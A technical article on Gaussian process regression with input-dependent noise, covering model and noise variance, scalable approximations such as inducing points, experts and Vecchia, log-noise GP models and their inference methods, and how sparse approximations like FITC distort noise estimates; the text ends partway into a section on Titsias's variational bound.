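# Input-dependent noise in scalable Gaussian process regression, and what calibrated variance says about a model's ignorance

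## Gaussian process regression and the two parts of its variance

Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function from a limited number of noisy measurements. Geostatisticians call it kriging, and engineers use it to build fast substitutes for slow computer simulations. Each prediction comes with a variance, which measures how far the true value may lie from the predicted one. The variance comes partly from having few measurements near the input, which more data would remedy, and partly from noise in the measurements themselves, which remains however much data is collected.

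Standard Gaussian process regression has two problems with large data sets. It assumes the noise is equally strong at every input, and its computation time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Each problem has remedies, but combining them is harder because the approximations that make the computation feasible also change the variance, and the reason for modelling the noise more carefully is to get a good variance.

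### Prior, kernel and posterior

Regression starts from n measurements y₁, …, yₙ at inputs x₁, …, xₙ. An input can be a single number, such as a time, or a list of numbers, such as the joint positions and speeds of a robot arm. The model is

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where f is the latent function, the noise-free function behind the measurements, and εᵢ is Gaussian noise with mean zero.

A Gaussian process (GP) specifies which functions are plausible before any data are seen. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), the field's standard textbook, defines a GP in its chapter *Regression* as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. Here the random variables are the values of the function f at different inputs. The definition lets us work with finitely many of these values at a time. For example, the function values at any ten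 inputs follow a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which is fully specified by ten means and a ten-by-ten covariance matrix. Users normally centre the data and set the prior means to zero, so nearly all of the modelling consists of choosing the covariances.

The covariances come from the kernel, a function k(x, x′) of two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

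where d is the distance between the inputs, s² is the prior variance of f at any one input, and ℓ is the length-scale. Function values one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At two length-scales the correlation is 0.14 and at three it is 0.01, so that one value carries almost no information about the other. A short length-scale therefore describes a wiggly function and a long one a smooth function. When there are several input variables, each usually gets its own length-scale. Functions from this kernel are extremely smooth, and for rougher ones there is the Matérn family of kernels, which has an extra parameter for the degree of smoothness.

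Under the prior, the measurements and the unknown value f(z) at a new input z share one joint Gaussian distribution. Fixing the measurements at their observed values leaves a Gaussian distribution for f(z), the posterior, with

mean μ(z) = c(z)ᵀ (K + N)⁻¹ y

variance v(z) = k(z, z) − c(z)ᵀ (K + N)⁻¹ c(z)

Here K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, c(z) lists the kernel values between z and each measured input, and N is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. In the textbook's homoscedastic model, every diagonal entry of N is the same number σ². The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is the prior variance at z minus a term for the information the measurements give about f(z).

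### One measurement, worked by hand

With a single measurement, the matrices are single numbers. If the prior variance is 1 and the measurement y has noise variance 0.1, then K + N = 1.1. At the measured input, the kernel value c is 1, so the posterior mean is y/1.1, or 0.91y, which is slightly closer to the prior mean of zero than y is. The posterior variance is 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.09. Further from the measured input, c falls, and the posterior mean and variance move back toward their prior values of 0 and 1.

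| Distance from the measurement | Posterior mean of f | Variance of f | Variance of a new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91y | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1 length-scale | 0.55y | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 length-scales | 0.12y | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Very far | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Far from all data, the formula gives the prior variance of 1, which makes GPs attractive as a guard against overconfidence. The distance at which this happens depends entirely on the length-scale, which the user has to choose or estimate.

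### Model variance and noise variance

The third column of the table is the model variance, the posterior variance of f. The last column is the predictive variance, the variance of a new measurement. It exceeds the model variance by 0.1 in every row. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives this difference from the rule that the variances of independent Gaussian quantities add, since a new measurement is f(z) plus fresh noise.

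predictive variance = model variance + noise variance

Many authors call the model variance epistemic uncertainty and the noise variance aleatoric uncertainty. More data reduces only the first. With one measurement at an input, the model variance there is 0.09. It falls to 0.0099 with ten measurements and 0.001 with a hundred. The predictive variance falls from 0.19 to 0.11 and then to 0.101, but it can't fall below the noise variance of 0.1.

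The two parts are not independent, however, because the formula for the model variance includes the noise variance. If the instrument in the example had a noise variance of 1, a single measurement would leave a model variance of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 instead of 0.09. A wrong noise estimate therefore makes both terms of the sum wrong. If the noise varies from place to place, the model variance does too, even if the measurements are evenly spread.

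The formula for v(z) does not contain y. Rasmussen and Williams point out that the posterior variance depends only on the inputs, which is a special property of the Gaussian distribution. More exactly, with fixed kernel parameters it depends on where the measurements lie and how noisy they are. In the worked case, a measurement of 0.2 and a measurement of 5 both leave a model variance of 0.09, although the second lies almost five standard deviations from what the prior predicts and ought to cast doubt on the model. Surprising data can widen the error bars only indirectly, when the user fits the kernel and noise parameters to them.

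### Fitting the parameters

The usual way to choose s², ℓ and σ² is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the observed measurements after averaging over all functions f. Its logarithm has a closed form:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ (K + N)⁻¹ y − ½ log |K + N| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term improves as the model fits the data better. The second, which contains the determinant |K + N|, penalizes flexibility, because a model under which many data sets are plausible spreads its probability across them and assigns less to the observed data.

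This procedure can tell noise from signal only if some measurements are close together. With one measurement, K + N is the single number s² + σ², and any division of that sum between function and noise gives the same likelihood. The same holds for many measurements if they all lie several length-scales apart. When inputs are close together, f is nearly equal at each of them, so disagreement between the measurements must be noise. Close pairs anywhere in the data help estimate a constant σ², but if the noise varies with the input, only pairs near a given input help estimate the noise there, so the estimate is weaker.

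The noise estimate also depends on the length-scale. Rasmussen and Williams show this with artificial data from a GP with length-scale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They fix the length-scale at a wrong value and choose the other parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood. With a length-scale of 0.3, the estimated noise drops to 0.00005 because the function is flexible enough to pass through nearly every point, and the error bars grow rapidly between the data. With a length-scale of 3, the estimate rises to 0.89, and the model treats most of the variation as noise around a slowly varying curve. The marginal likelihood is clearly higher for the true values than for either alternative, so fitting all the parameters jointly works in this example. But an error in the kernel can cause an error in the noise estimate.

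### The cost of exact computation, and three ways around it

Computing either the posterior or the marginal likelihood requires solving a system of equations with the n-by-n matrix K + N, and the marginal likelihood also requires the matrix's determinant. The standard routine, Cholesky factorisation, takes about n³/6 operations, so ten times as much data means a thousand times as much work. Fitting repeats the factorisation at every step. Storage grows with n², and for a million measurements the matrix has 10¹² entries, which take up eight terabytes in double precision.

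Exact computation is therefore customarily limited to about 10,000 points, though newer methods have raised that limit. Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, describes iterative solvers, which replace the factorisation with repeated matrix multiplications and approach the exact answer to a chosen tolerance. Wang and colleagues used such solvers on graphics processors to pass a million points in 2019. Noack, Risser and colleagues (2025), in *gp2Scale*, reached 10 million with kernels that make most entries of K exactly zero. They needed 1,024 A100 graphics processors and estimate that a full run would take about a week. For most users, approximation is still the only practical option, and it comes in three main forms.

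Inducing points are a small set of m inputs whose function values summarize the whole training set. The method assumes that the data affect predictions of f only through those m values. It replaces K with C M⁻¹ Cᵀ, where M holds the covariances among the inducing points and C those between the training inputs and the inducing points. This reduces the number of operations from about n³ to nm², or from 10¹⁸ to 10¹² for a million measurements and a thousand inducing points. Later versions process the data in small random batches and can handle even larger datasets. In their review *When Gaussian Process Meets Big Data*, Liu, Ong and colleagues (2018) find that such methods capture broad patterns well but often filter out local ones, because a limited number of points has to cover the entire input space.

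Experts are separate GPs, each trained on one part of the data. If each part holds m measurements, the total computation is again of order nm², and different machines can train the experts in parallel. The simplest scheme uses only the expert responsible for the region around z. Its predictions can jump at the borders between regions, so most schemes combine the predictions of several experts and give more weight to those with a small variance at z. Experts capture local detail well, including functions that vary quickly in one region and slowly in another. The review by Liu and colleagues lists two weaknesses, which are the reverse of those of inducing points. Experts miss long-range patterns and may overfit their own part of the data.

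Conditioning on near neighbours goes back to a 1988 paper by Vecchia in spatial statistics. Any joint density is a product of conditional densities, one for each measurement given all the earlier ones. Vecchia's approximation keeps only a few nearest neighbours among those earlier measurements. This replaces the large matrix with many tiny ones, and computation time grows in proportion to n. Gyger, Furrer and Sigrist (2025), in *Vecchia-Inducing-Points Full-Scale Approximations for Gaussian Processes*, expect this to work best with few input dimensions and moderately smooth functions, since good neighbours are hard to find in many dimensions. Inducing points suit smoother functions and more dimensions. Their method uses inducing points for the large-scale shape of f and neighbours for what remains.

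### Scores for predictions and for variances

To compare such methods, researchers hold back some measurements as a test set. The most familiar score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted mean and the measurement. The approximations can differ widely on this score. On 20,000 points of United States topography, Noack and colleagues report an RMSE of about 267 for a widely used inducing-point method, 150 for the Vecchia approximation and 136 for their exact GP. On the 10 million temperature readings, the RMSEs were 5.90, 2.86 and 2.85, from one run each, so the exact GP, run on a supercomputer, was barely more accurate there than the Vecchia approximation, which conditions on neighbours.

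RMSE has the same units as the data. The standardised mean squared error (SMSE) removes them by dividing the mean squared error by the variance of the test measurements. Always predicting the average gives an SMSE of about 1, and a perfect prediction gives 0.

Neither RMSE nor SMSE makes any use of the variance. A model could multiply all its variances by a hundred and keep the same score. The negative log predictive density does use it. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and predictive variance V, its value at a test measurement y is

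½ log(2πV) + (y − μ)² / 2V

Lower scores are better. Suppose a prediction misses by 1. The score is 4.77 with V = 0.1, 1.42 with V = 1, and 2.12 with V = 10. Overconfidence is penalized most here, but excessive caution is penalized too. V must be the full predictive variance, including noise, because the test measurements are noisy.

The mean standardised log loss (MSLL) averages this quantity over the test set and subtracts the score of a trivial model that always predicts the mean and variance of the training data. A model that does no better than the trivial one therefore scores zero, and good models have negative scores. Rasmussen and Williams report both standardised scores for predicting the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 positions, velocities and accelerations. Their 2006 results use an approximate GP built on 4,096 of the 44,484 training points.

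| Method | SMSE | MSLL |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.075 | −1.29 |
| Physics-based model of the arm | 0.104 | none |
| Locally weighted projection regression | 0.040 | none |
| GP regression | 0.011 | −2.25 |

Two of the methods have no MSLL because they produce no variance. The MSLL depends on the quality of both the mean and the variance, so a better score may come from smaller errors in the mean alone. It is also an average, so a good score can hide poor calibration, with intervals that are too narrow in one region and too wide in another.

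### Where the noise varies

Noise whose variance depends on the input is called heteroscedastic. A simple example illustrates what a model loses by ignoring it. Let f be known exactly, and let the noise variance be 0.01 over half of the inputs and 1 over the other half. The best constant noise variance is the average, 0.505, which gives an expected negative log predictive density of 1.08. Using the correct variance in each half improves this to 0.27 but leaves the RMSE unchanged.

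Noise that varies with the input is fairly common in real data. Liu, Ong and Cai (2018), in *Large-scale Heteroscedastic Regression via Gaussian Process*, mention volatility forecasting, where the goal is to predict the changing variance of a price, and cosmological redshift estimation, where the values are less certain for faint galaxies than for bright ones. They also fitted a model with a second GP for the logarithm of the noise variance to 35,000 protein-structure records, keeping another 10,730 for testing, and the estimated noise variances differed widely between records. On the robot-arm data that Rasmussen and Williams had used, however, they found almost constant noise, and a comparable model with a single σ² did just as well on both SMSE and MSLL.

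## A second Gaussian process for the logarithm of the noise

The model that Liu and colleagues fitted to the protein records goes back to 1997. In that year Goldberg, Williams and Bishop, in *Regression with Input-dependent Noise*, treated the noise level as a second unknown function and gave it a GP of its own. Their model is

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where εᵢ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance exp(g(xᵢ))

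The latent function f has the same kind of GP prior as before. The log-noise process g has a GP prior with its own mean μ₀ and kernel, and is independent of f before any data are observed. If g is constant, the model reduces to ordinary GP regression.

A GP can take negative values, but a variance must be positive. If a GP modelled the noise variance directly, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it would give a 16% probability to negative variances. Modelling the logarithm of the variance and then exponentiating it ensures that the variance is positive. It also makes a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall in the noise equally plausible, which suits a quantity that often ranges over several orders of magnitude.

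The mean μ₀ needs more care than the mean of f. Users can centre the measurements so that a zero mean suits f, but they can't centre the noise because, as Liu and colleagues point out, nobody observes it. Goldberg and colleagues set μ₀ to zero, which puts the typical noise variance at 1 and happened to suit their test data. Lázaro-Gredilla and Titsias (2011), in *Variational Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression*, called this an arbitrary preference and estimated μ₀ with the other parameters. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) also keeps μ₀ as a parameter, the average log noise variance over all inputs. The choice matters most far from the data, where g returns to μ₀. Salimi, Warne and Drovandi (2026), in *Bayesian inference for ordinary differential equations models with heteroscedastic measurement error*, centre and scale the measurements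 and then use zero. If the scaled measurements have variance 1, the default noise variance equals the total variance of the data.

### Why exact inference is lost

If g were known at the training inputs, the formulas for ordinary GP regression would still hold, with the values exp(g(xᵢ)) on the diagonal of N. But g is unknown, and it enters the likelihood through the inverse and the determinant of K + N. The posterior of g is therefore not Gaussian, and averaging over it requires an n-dimensional integral with no closed form. The marginal likelihood, used to fit the kernel parameters, contains the same integral.

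A single measurement shows how far from Gaussian the evidence is. Suppose f is known and the measurement misses it by r. Up to a constant, the log likelihood of g at that input is

−½g − ½r² exp(−g)

The likelihood of the noise variance given a residual r is highest at r². For r = 1, the likelihood of a noise variance of 100 is only six times lower than that of 1, but the likelihood of 0.01 is more than 10²⁰ times lower. A single large residual therefore almost rules out low noise, but a single small one is only weak evidence against high noise, because noisy instruments sometimes give accurate readings.

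This model loses those formulas, but its error bars can now depend on the measured values even if the kernel parameters stay fixed. A surprising measurement raises g nearby and widens the error bars there.

### What uncertainty about the noise does to a prediction

Suppose an inference method has produced a Gaussian approximation for each process at a new input z. The latent function has mean μ and model variance v, and g has mean γ and variance τ². For any particular value of g, a new measurement has mean μ and variance v + exp(g). The mean is the same for every g, so the overall variance is just the average of v + exp(g). To average exp(g), complete the square in the exponent:

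g − (g − γ)²/2τ² = γ + τ²/2 − (g − γ − τ²)²/2τ²

The last term is the exponent of another Gaussian density and integrates to the same constant as the original. What remains is the log-normal formula,

predictive variance = v + exp(γ + τ²/2)

Take the earlier example, with a model variance of 0.09 and a noise variance most likely near 0.1, so that γ = log 0.1.

| Variance of g (τ²) | Median noise variance | Expected noise variance | Predictive variance |
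|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The expected noise rises because errors in g affect exp(g) asymmetrically. If g is 2 higher than estimated, the noise variance is 0.74 instead of 0.1, but if g is 2 lower, it falls only to 0.014. More data would bring the expected noise closer to the true noise, but would not lower it on average. For τ² = 1, the true noise is below the original expected value 69% of the time and occasionally much higher.

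The predictive distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with the same mean but different variances, so it has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian of the same variance. With τ² = 1 and a negligible model variance, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean covers 94% of new measurements, close to the usual 95%. But 1.5% of measurements fall more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. Setting an alarm threshold for rare events therefore requires the whole mixture, not just its variance.

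### Sampling the noise

Goldberg and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces a long sequence of random draws whose distribution approaches the posterior. In each round, the sampler first draws the values of f at the training inputs from a Gaussian, with g fixed. Then, with f fixed, it goes through the inputs one at a time, drawing a candidate for g at each from the prior given g at the other inputs, and keeps the candidate with a probability proportional to the single-measurement likelihood above. The sampler rejected about two-thirds of the candidates and drew again each time. Finally, it proposes small random changes to the kernel parameters of both processes. To predict, it draws ten values of g at the new input for each stored set of draws and averages the resulting Gaussians.

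Their test used 60 measurements of a sine curve with noise whose standard deviation rose steadily from 0.5 to 1.5. After 3,000 rounds, with the first 1,000 discarded, the inferred noise closely followed the true noise. The data determined the length-scale of f well, at 0.22 ± 0.1, but determined that of g much less well, because the noise changed slowly and the data covered only a short stretch of the change.

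Changing one value of g at a time explores the posterior slowly. Patil, Gramacy and colleagues (2025) report in *Vecchia approximated Bayesian heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* that this approach was barely feasible for about 100 measurements. They use elliptical slice sampling, a 2010 method that updates all the values together. It draws a new set of values from the prior, traces an ellipse through that set and the current one, and tries points on the ellipse ever closer to the current set until one passes a likelihood test, usually within a few tries.

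### The most likely noise

For years most researchers avoided sampling altogether. Kersting, Plagemann and colleagues (2007), in *Most Likely Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced the posterior of g with a single best estimate, which they found by iteration:

1. Fit an ordinary GP with constant noise.
2. Estimate the noise variance at each training input from the gap between the measurement and the prediction, and take its logarithm.
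3. Fit a second GP to these logarithms.
4. Refit the GP for f with the noise variances that the second GP predicts.
5. Go back to step 2 until the estimates settle.

In step 2 they draw at least 100 values from the current predictive distribution and average half the squared difference between each draw and the measurement. With many draws, this average approaches half the squared residual plus half the predictive variance. A measurement exactly on the curve therefore still gets a positive noise estimate, so its logarithm is finite. The method of Salimi and colleagues alternates in the same way but takes the logarithm of the squared residual itself. For Gaussian noise, this logarithm is too low by 1.27 on average. Potter, Moran and colleagues (2026) correct this bias in *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets*, since it would otherwise shrink the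 estimated noise variance to 28% of its true value.

The iteration uses only standard GP software, but it is not guaranteed to converge. Kersting and colleagues saw it oscillate occasionally, though only around reasonably accurate estimates. Compared with constant noise, the method lowered the average negative log predictive density without changing the squared errors. The average fell from 1.57 to 1.46 in ten random splits of 100 points from Goldberg's sine curve, and from 0.78 to 0.35 on another artificial data set.

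Using a single best estimate of the noise amounts to setting τ² to zero, which leaves out the extra expected noise in the table above. Patil and colleagues show the effect on accelerometer readings from a simulated motorcycle crash, a standard test for uneven noise. The most probable noise curve was much wigglier than the average over the full posterior and lay below most of the sampled noise variances. Averaging over the posterior gave a smoother prediction with generally wider error bars.

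### A variational bound

Lázaro-Gredilla and Titsias kept a full distribution for g at a cost close to that of an ordinary GP. Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, here one in which f and g are independent and g is Gaussian. Closeness can't be computed directly, but maximising a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood has the same effect. If g has means γᵢ and covariance matrix Σ at the training inputs, the bound is

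log N(y; 0, K + R) − ¼ trace(Σ) − KL

N(y; 0, K + R) is the marginal likelihood of an ordinary GP whose noise variances are the diagonal entries of R. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of g differs from its prior. The best distribution for f follows exactly from that of g, so only γ and Σ remain to be found. For 100 measurements, these have 5,150 free entries. At the maximum, all of them provably depend on only n numbers, one per measurement, which makes the optimisation far easier.

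The entries of R are exp(γᵢ − τᵢ²/2), where τᵢ² is the variance of g at input i. The predictive variance has +τᵢ²/2 instead. The signs differ because fitting f weights each measurement by one over its noise variance, and the average of exp(−gᵢ) is exp(−γᵢ + τᵢ²/2), whose reciprocal is the entry in R. With γᵢ = log 0.1 and τᵢ² = 1, the method weights a measurement as if its noise variance were 0.06 but predicts new measurements with a noise variance of 0.16. In the one-measurement example, the model variance is 0.06 instead of the 0.09 that a known noise variance of 0.1 would give. Uncertainty about the noise makes f look better known than it is because the method treats f and g as independent after seeing the data.

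The approximation was still good in their 2011 tests. On 100 points, with the kernel parameters fixed at their true values, it nearly matched the posterior from elliptical slice sampling and took 4 seconds instead of 400. They also compared it with a constant-noise model and with a point estimate of g on 300 random splits of each data set. The scores are average negative log predictive densities, so lower is better.

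| Data | Constant noise | Point estimate of g | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's sine curve | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.45 |
| Motorcycle crash | 4.59 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| Sample from the model itself | 2.22 | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| Step function with constant noise | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.59 |

The point estimate overfitted severely when it had more than ten free noise values. The variational method had its clearest practical success on exchange rates. Lázaro-Gredilla and Titsias set f to zero, as is usual for daily returns, so all variation in the data was noise and the model did not have to separate it from a signal. The method's squared error in forecasting the variance 30 days ahead was 38% lower than that of GARCH, a standard model in finance that computes each day's variance from the previous day's variance and squared return. The two methods had equal error one day ahead.

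### Three things that resemble varying noise

In heteroscedastic noise, large residuals cluster at nearby inputs. Heavy-tailed noise also produces occasional large residuals, but they can occur anywhere. Lázaro-Gredilla and Titsias note that the log-noise model includes this case. If the kernel of g makes its values at different inputs independent, each measurement gets its own random variance, and the noise is equally heavy-tailed at every input.

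Errors in the inputs add more noise where f is steep. Where the slope is 3, an input error with standard deviation 0.1 produces an output error with standard deviation of about 0.3, which adds about 0.09 to the noise variance. At the top of a peak, the same input error adds almost nothing. The log-noise process can learn this pattern from the residuals, but because its prior is independent of f, it can't use the slope to predict where the noise will be high.

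The hardest case to tell apart from input-dependent noise is a function that is smooth in one region and wiggly in another. *Nonstationary Gaussian Process Regression using Point Estimates of Local Smoothness* (Plagemann, Kersting and Burgard, 2008) models such functions with a latent process for the local smoothness of f. *Chained Gaussian Processes* (Saul, Hensman and colleagues, 2016) describes related models in which the amplitude of f varies, including one that puts a log GP on both the amplitude and the noise variance. A second measurement at the same input would separate wiggles from noise, because only the wiggles would repeat, but many data sets don't have one.

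### One measurement per input

With one measurement per input, maximizing the likelihood alone doesn't give sensible estimates of the curve and the noise. If the curve passes exactly through a measurement, the density there grows without limit as the noise shrinks to zero. Bishop and Qazaz warned in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise* (1997) that maximum likelihood gives highly biased results when the noise depends on the input. The priors on f and g have to prevent these failures, and they also determine which variation in the data is treated as noise.

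Suppose three equally spaced measurements are 0, 1 and 0, and f has a prior variance of 1. The middle value may be a noisy reading of a smooth function or an accurate reading of a narrow bump. The table gives the likelihood of each explanation relative to a smooth function with low noise.

| Explanation | Length-scale of f | Noise variances | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth function, low noise | 2 spacings | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 |
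| Noise high at the middle input only | 2 spacings | 0.01, 1, 0.01 | 6,200 |
| Noise high at all three inputs | 2 spacings | 1, 1, 1 | 2,600 |
| Narrow bump | ½ spacing | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4,900 |

The first explanation fits the data poorly, and the other three fit about equally well. Which of those three is most plausible depends on the length-scale of g. Suppose that g has a prior mean of log 0.01 and a standard deviation of 2. If its length-scale is half a spacing, a jump in the noise at the middle input alone is 2.3 standard deviations from what the neighbours predict, which is unusual but possible. If its length-scale is two spacings, the jump is 13 standard deviations away, which leaves a bump or noise that is high throughout as the plausible explanations. Patil and colleagues include an optional restriction, taken from earlier work by Binois and colleagues, that the noise must vary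 more slowly than f. This keeps isolated bumps from being mistaken for noise, but it would be wrong for an instrument that abruptly switches to a less precise setting.

More data from other regions of the input space can also change whether the model attributes a bump to f or to noise, though not always correctly. An ordinary kernel has one length-scale for all inputs. If f is smooth nearly everywhere, the fitted length-scale will be long, which makes a real bump very improbable under the prior on f. The model can then explain the bump more easily as a local rise in noise, provided g is flexible enough.

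Kersting and colleagues tested their model on measurements of background radioactivity in Germany, to which the organisers of a 2004 forecasting competition had added a local outbreak. The model treated the outbreak as noise and smoothed it away, although a monitoring network exists to detect such events. Its mean squared error was 58, against 25 for the constant-noise GP, yet its negative log predictive density, which takes the variance into account, was better, at 4.21 against 6.84. Lázaro-Gredilla and Titsias found a similar pattern on a telecommunications data set with 26 input variables. The negative log predictive density improved from 2.91 to 1.80, while the normalised squared error rose from 0.024 to 0.093. The median squared error fell, so the model did better on typical points and much worse on a few.

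The approach works when the mean and the log noise both vary slowly compared with the spacing of the inputs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Structure-Property Mapping of Spinodoid Metamaterials via Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) studied sponge-like materials whose structure comes from a random generator, so one design can have many stiffnesses. They simulated each design once. They argue that similar designs have similar distributions of stiffness, so the residuals of neighbouring designs serve as approximate repeats. They modelled the log noise as a linear function of the design angles instead of a GP, so it can't form a local spike. Along a path that varied one angle, the density score improved for all nine stiffness components and calibration improved for eight, while the average error changed little for most of them. When they optimised a design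 assuming constant noise, its predicted failure rate was 0.9%, within the target of 1%, but 1,000 fresh simulations gave a rate between 2.7% and 5.4%.

The argument from neighbours also requires that f hardly changes from one input to the next. With a prior variance of 1 for f and a noise variance of 0.1, noise accounts for 95% of the expected squared difference between two measurements a tenth of a length-scale apart, but only 20% at a full length-scale. Even with f known exactly, it takes about 33 measurements in each of two regions to detect, at two standard deviations, that the noise variance is twice as large in one as in the other. Salimi and colleagues illustrate the need for enough data with a simulated system whose noise grows over time. With few observations, the constant-noise and varying-noise models gave similar parameter estimates, and the constant-noise model's overconfidence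 became apparent only with denser data.

When the inputs lie several length-scales apart, the data can't distinguish a function whose amplitude grows in some region from noise that grows by the same amount there, just as they can't distinguish s² from a constant σ². The two explanations give the same likelihood for any measured values. They also give the same predictive variance at a new input far from the others, so no score on single held-out measurements can distinguish them. They differ only in how much of that variance is model variance, and so in whether more measurements there would help.

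## How sparse approximations distort the noise estimate

A sparse approximation changes the estimated noise as a side effect, even when the model has a constant σ² instead of a log-noise process. A small set of inducing points can't reproduce all the variation in f, and the model accounts for the rest elsewhere, often as noise.

### What the inducing points miss

Write Q for C M⁻¹ Cᵀ, the inducing-point approximation to the exact covariance K. With constant noise, the exact covariance of the measurements is

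K + σ²I = Q + (K − Q) + σ²I

where I is the identity matrix. The middle part, K − Q, is the posterior covariance of f given exact readings at the inducing points. Its diagonal entries, λᵢ, are zero at an inducing point and approach the prior variance s² far from all of them. With a single inducing point and s² = 1, λ is 0.22 at half a length-scale, 0.63 at one and 0.98 at two.

The classic approximations differ in how much of K − Q they keep.

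| Approximation | Covariance of the training measurements |
|---|---|
| DTC (deterministic training conditional) | Q + σ²I |
| FITC (fully independent training conditional) | Q + diagonal of (K − Q) + σ²I |
| PIC (partially independent conditional) | Q + diagonal blocks of (K − Q) + σ²I |

DTC drops the variation that the sparse curve misses. FITC keeps its variance at each measurement but not the covariances between measurements. PIC divides the data into blocks and also keeps the covariances within each block, so neighbours in the same block can share a deviation from the sparse curve. However, Liu and colleagues point out that PIC's predictions may jump at block boundaries.

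### Why FITC's constant noise comes out too low

A diagonal covariance matrix represents errors that are independent across measurements, and the model's noise has the same form. When fitted to data, FITC is therefore equivalent to a GP with covariance Q and a noise variance of σ² + λᵢ at input i. But the variation in f that the inducing points miss is not really independent across inputs. For example, if two measurements are a tenth of a length-scale apart, and the nearer one is a full length-scale from the only inducing point, the missed parts of f at the two inputs have a correlation above 0.99, which FITC sets to zero.

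*Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* (Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen, 2016) explains why this lowers σ². The marginal likelihood penalizes flexibility, so it favours a small σ² as long as the data still fit. In an exact GP, measurements far from the curve keep σ² from falling, but in FITC, λᵢ can account for those measurements if no inducing point lies near them. Fitting also positions the inducing points, so it can place them beside measurements that happen to lie close to the curve.

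Suppose the curve misses one measurement by 0.1 and another by 1, purely by chance. The best constant noise variance is the average squared miss, 0.505. If there is an inducing point at the first measurement and none near the second, and the prior variance is 0.99, then a σ² of 0.01 gives the two measurements noise variances of 0.01 and 1. This makes the likelihood about five times higher than the best constant variance does.

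Bauer and colleagues searched for the best solution under FITC's objective on 100 points of a one-dimensional test set. The exact GP estimated the noise standard deviation for these points at 0.274. With eight inducing points, FITC's best solution had almost no constant noise, even though its curve did not pass through every point.

Liu and colleagues found a similar gap on 10,000 points from an artificial two-variable function whose noise varied over the inputs. With 300 inducing points each, FITC gave a σ² of 0.0030 and a variational sparse GP gave 0.0309. No single value is correct for such data, so the comparison shows only how far the methods disagree. FITC's full predictive variance followed the general shape of the true noise, but with unstable peaks and valleys. FITC also had a better MSLL than the constant-noise methods but a less accurate mean.

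A low estimate of the noise variance σ² does not show that the model fits well. When FITC makes a prediction, it counts its diagonal correction λ as model variance, so real noise can appear as uncertainty about the function f. Bauer and colleagues warn that this causes methods to fail if they choose new measurements by separating noise from uncertainty about f.

### A method built on the side effect

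Snelson and Ghahramani, who introduced FITC under another name, made deliberate use of its varying variance. FITC can raise the variance in a region only by keeping inducing points away from it, and then it can no longer follow f there. Snelson and Ghahramani (2006), in *Variable noise and dimensionality reduction for sparse Gaussian processes*, gave each inducing point its own uncertainty h, which they added to the diagonal of M:

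M → M + diag(h₁, …, hₘ)

The inducing points then act like noisy readings of f instead of exact ones. At a lone inducing point with s² = 1, λ is 1 − 1/(1 + h), which is 0 for h = 0, 0.5 for h = 1 and 0.9 for h = 9. A very large h removes almost all of the point's influence. The model can therefore raise the variance in a region and still follow f there. But its effective noise variance must stay between σ² and σ² + s², a limit that a log-noise process does not have.

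They tested the extension on two artificial data sets with uneven noise, two environmental ones and the motorcycle data. The table gives the average negative log predictive density, followed by the mean squared error. Lower is better for both.

| Data | Exact GP | FITC | FITC with h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 3.09 / 14.2 | 2.74 / 17.0 | 2.57 / 14.4 |
| Artificial, from a 2006 competition | 0.860 / 0.573 | 0.380 / 0.571 | 0.383 / 0.562 |
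| Sulphur dioxide, one day ahead | not run | 4.309 / 0.812 | 4.306 / 0.809 |
| Daily maximum temperature | not run | 0.071 / 0.071 | 0.077 / 0.073 |
| Motorcycle crash | 4.6 / 260 | 4.5 / 260 | 11.2 / 280 |

On the first data set, FITC had a better density score but a less accurate mean, and the extension recovered most of the lost accuracy. The extension made almost no difference on the next three data sets. On the motorcycle data, with 123 training points, it failed badly. The fitted length-scale became too short, and the variance shrank around individual training points.

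Snelson and Ghahramani also compared FITC with an exact GP on the same 1,000 temperature records. Although FITC only approximates the exact GP, it scored better, with 0.16 against 0.56 (lower is better). They suspected that FITC was capturing uneven noise, but the squared error also fell, from 0.11 to 0.08, so part of the gain came from better mean predictions.

### Titsias's bound and noise that comes out too high

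In 2009 Titsias proposed leaving the GP prior unchanged and approximating the posterior instead. His method maximises a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, which Titsias (2025), in *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, restates as

log p(y) ≥ log N(y; 0, Q + σ²I) − trace(K − Q) / 2σ²

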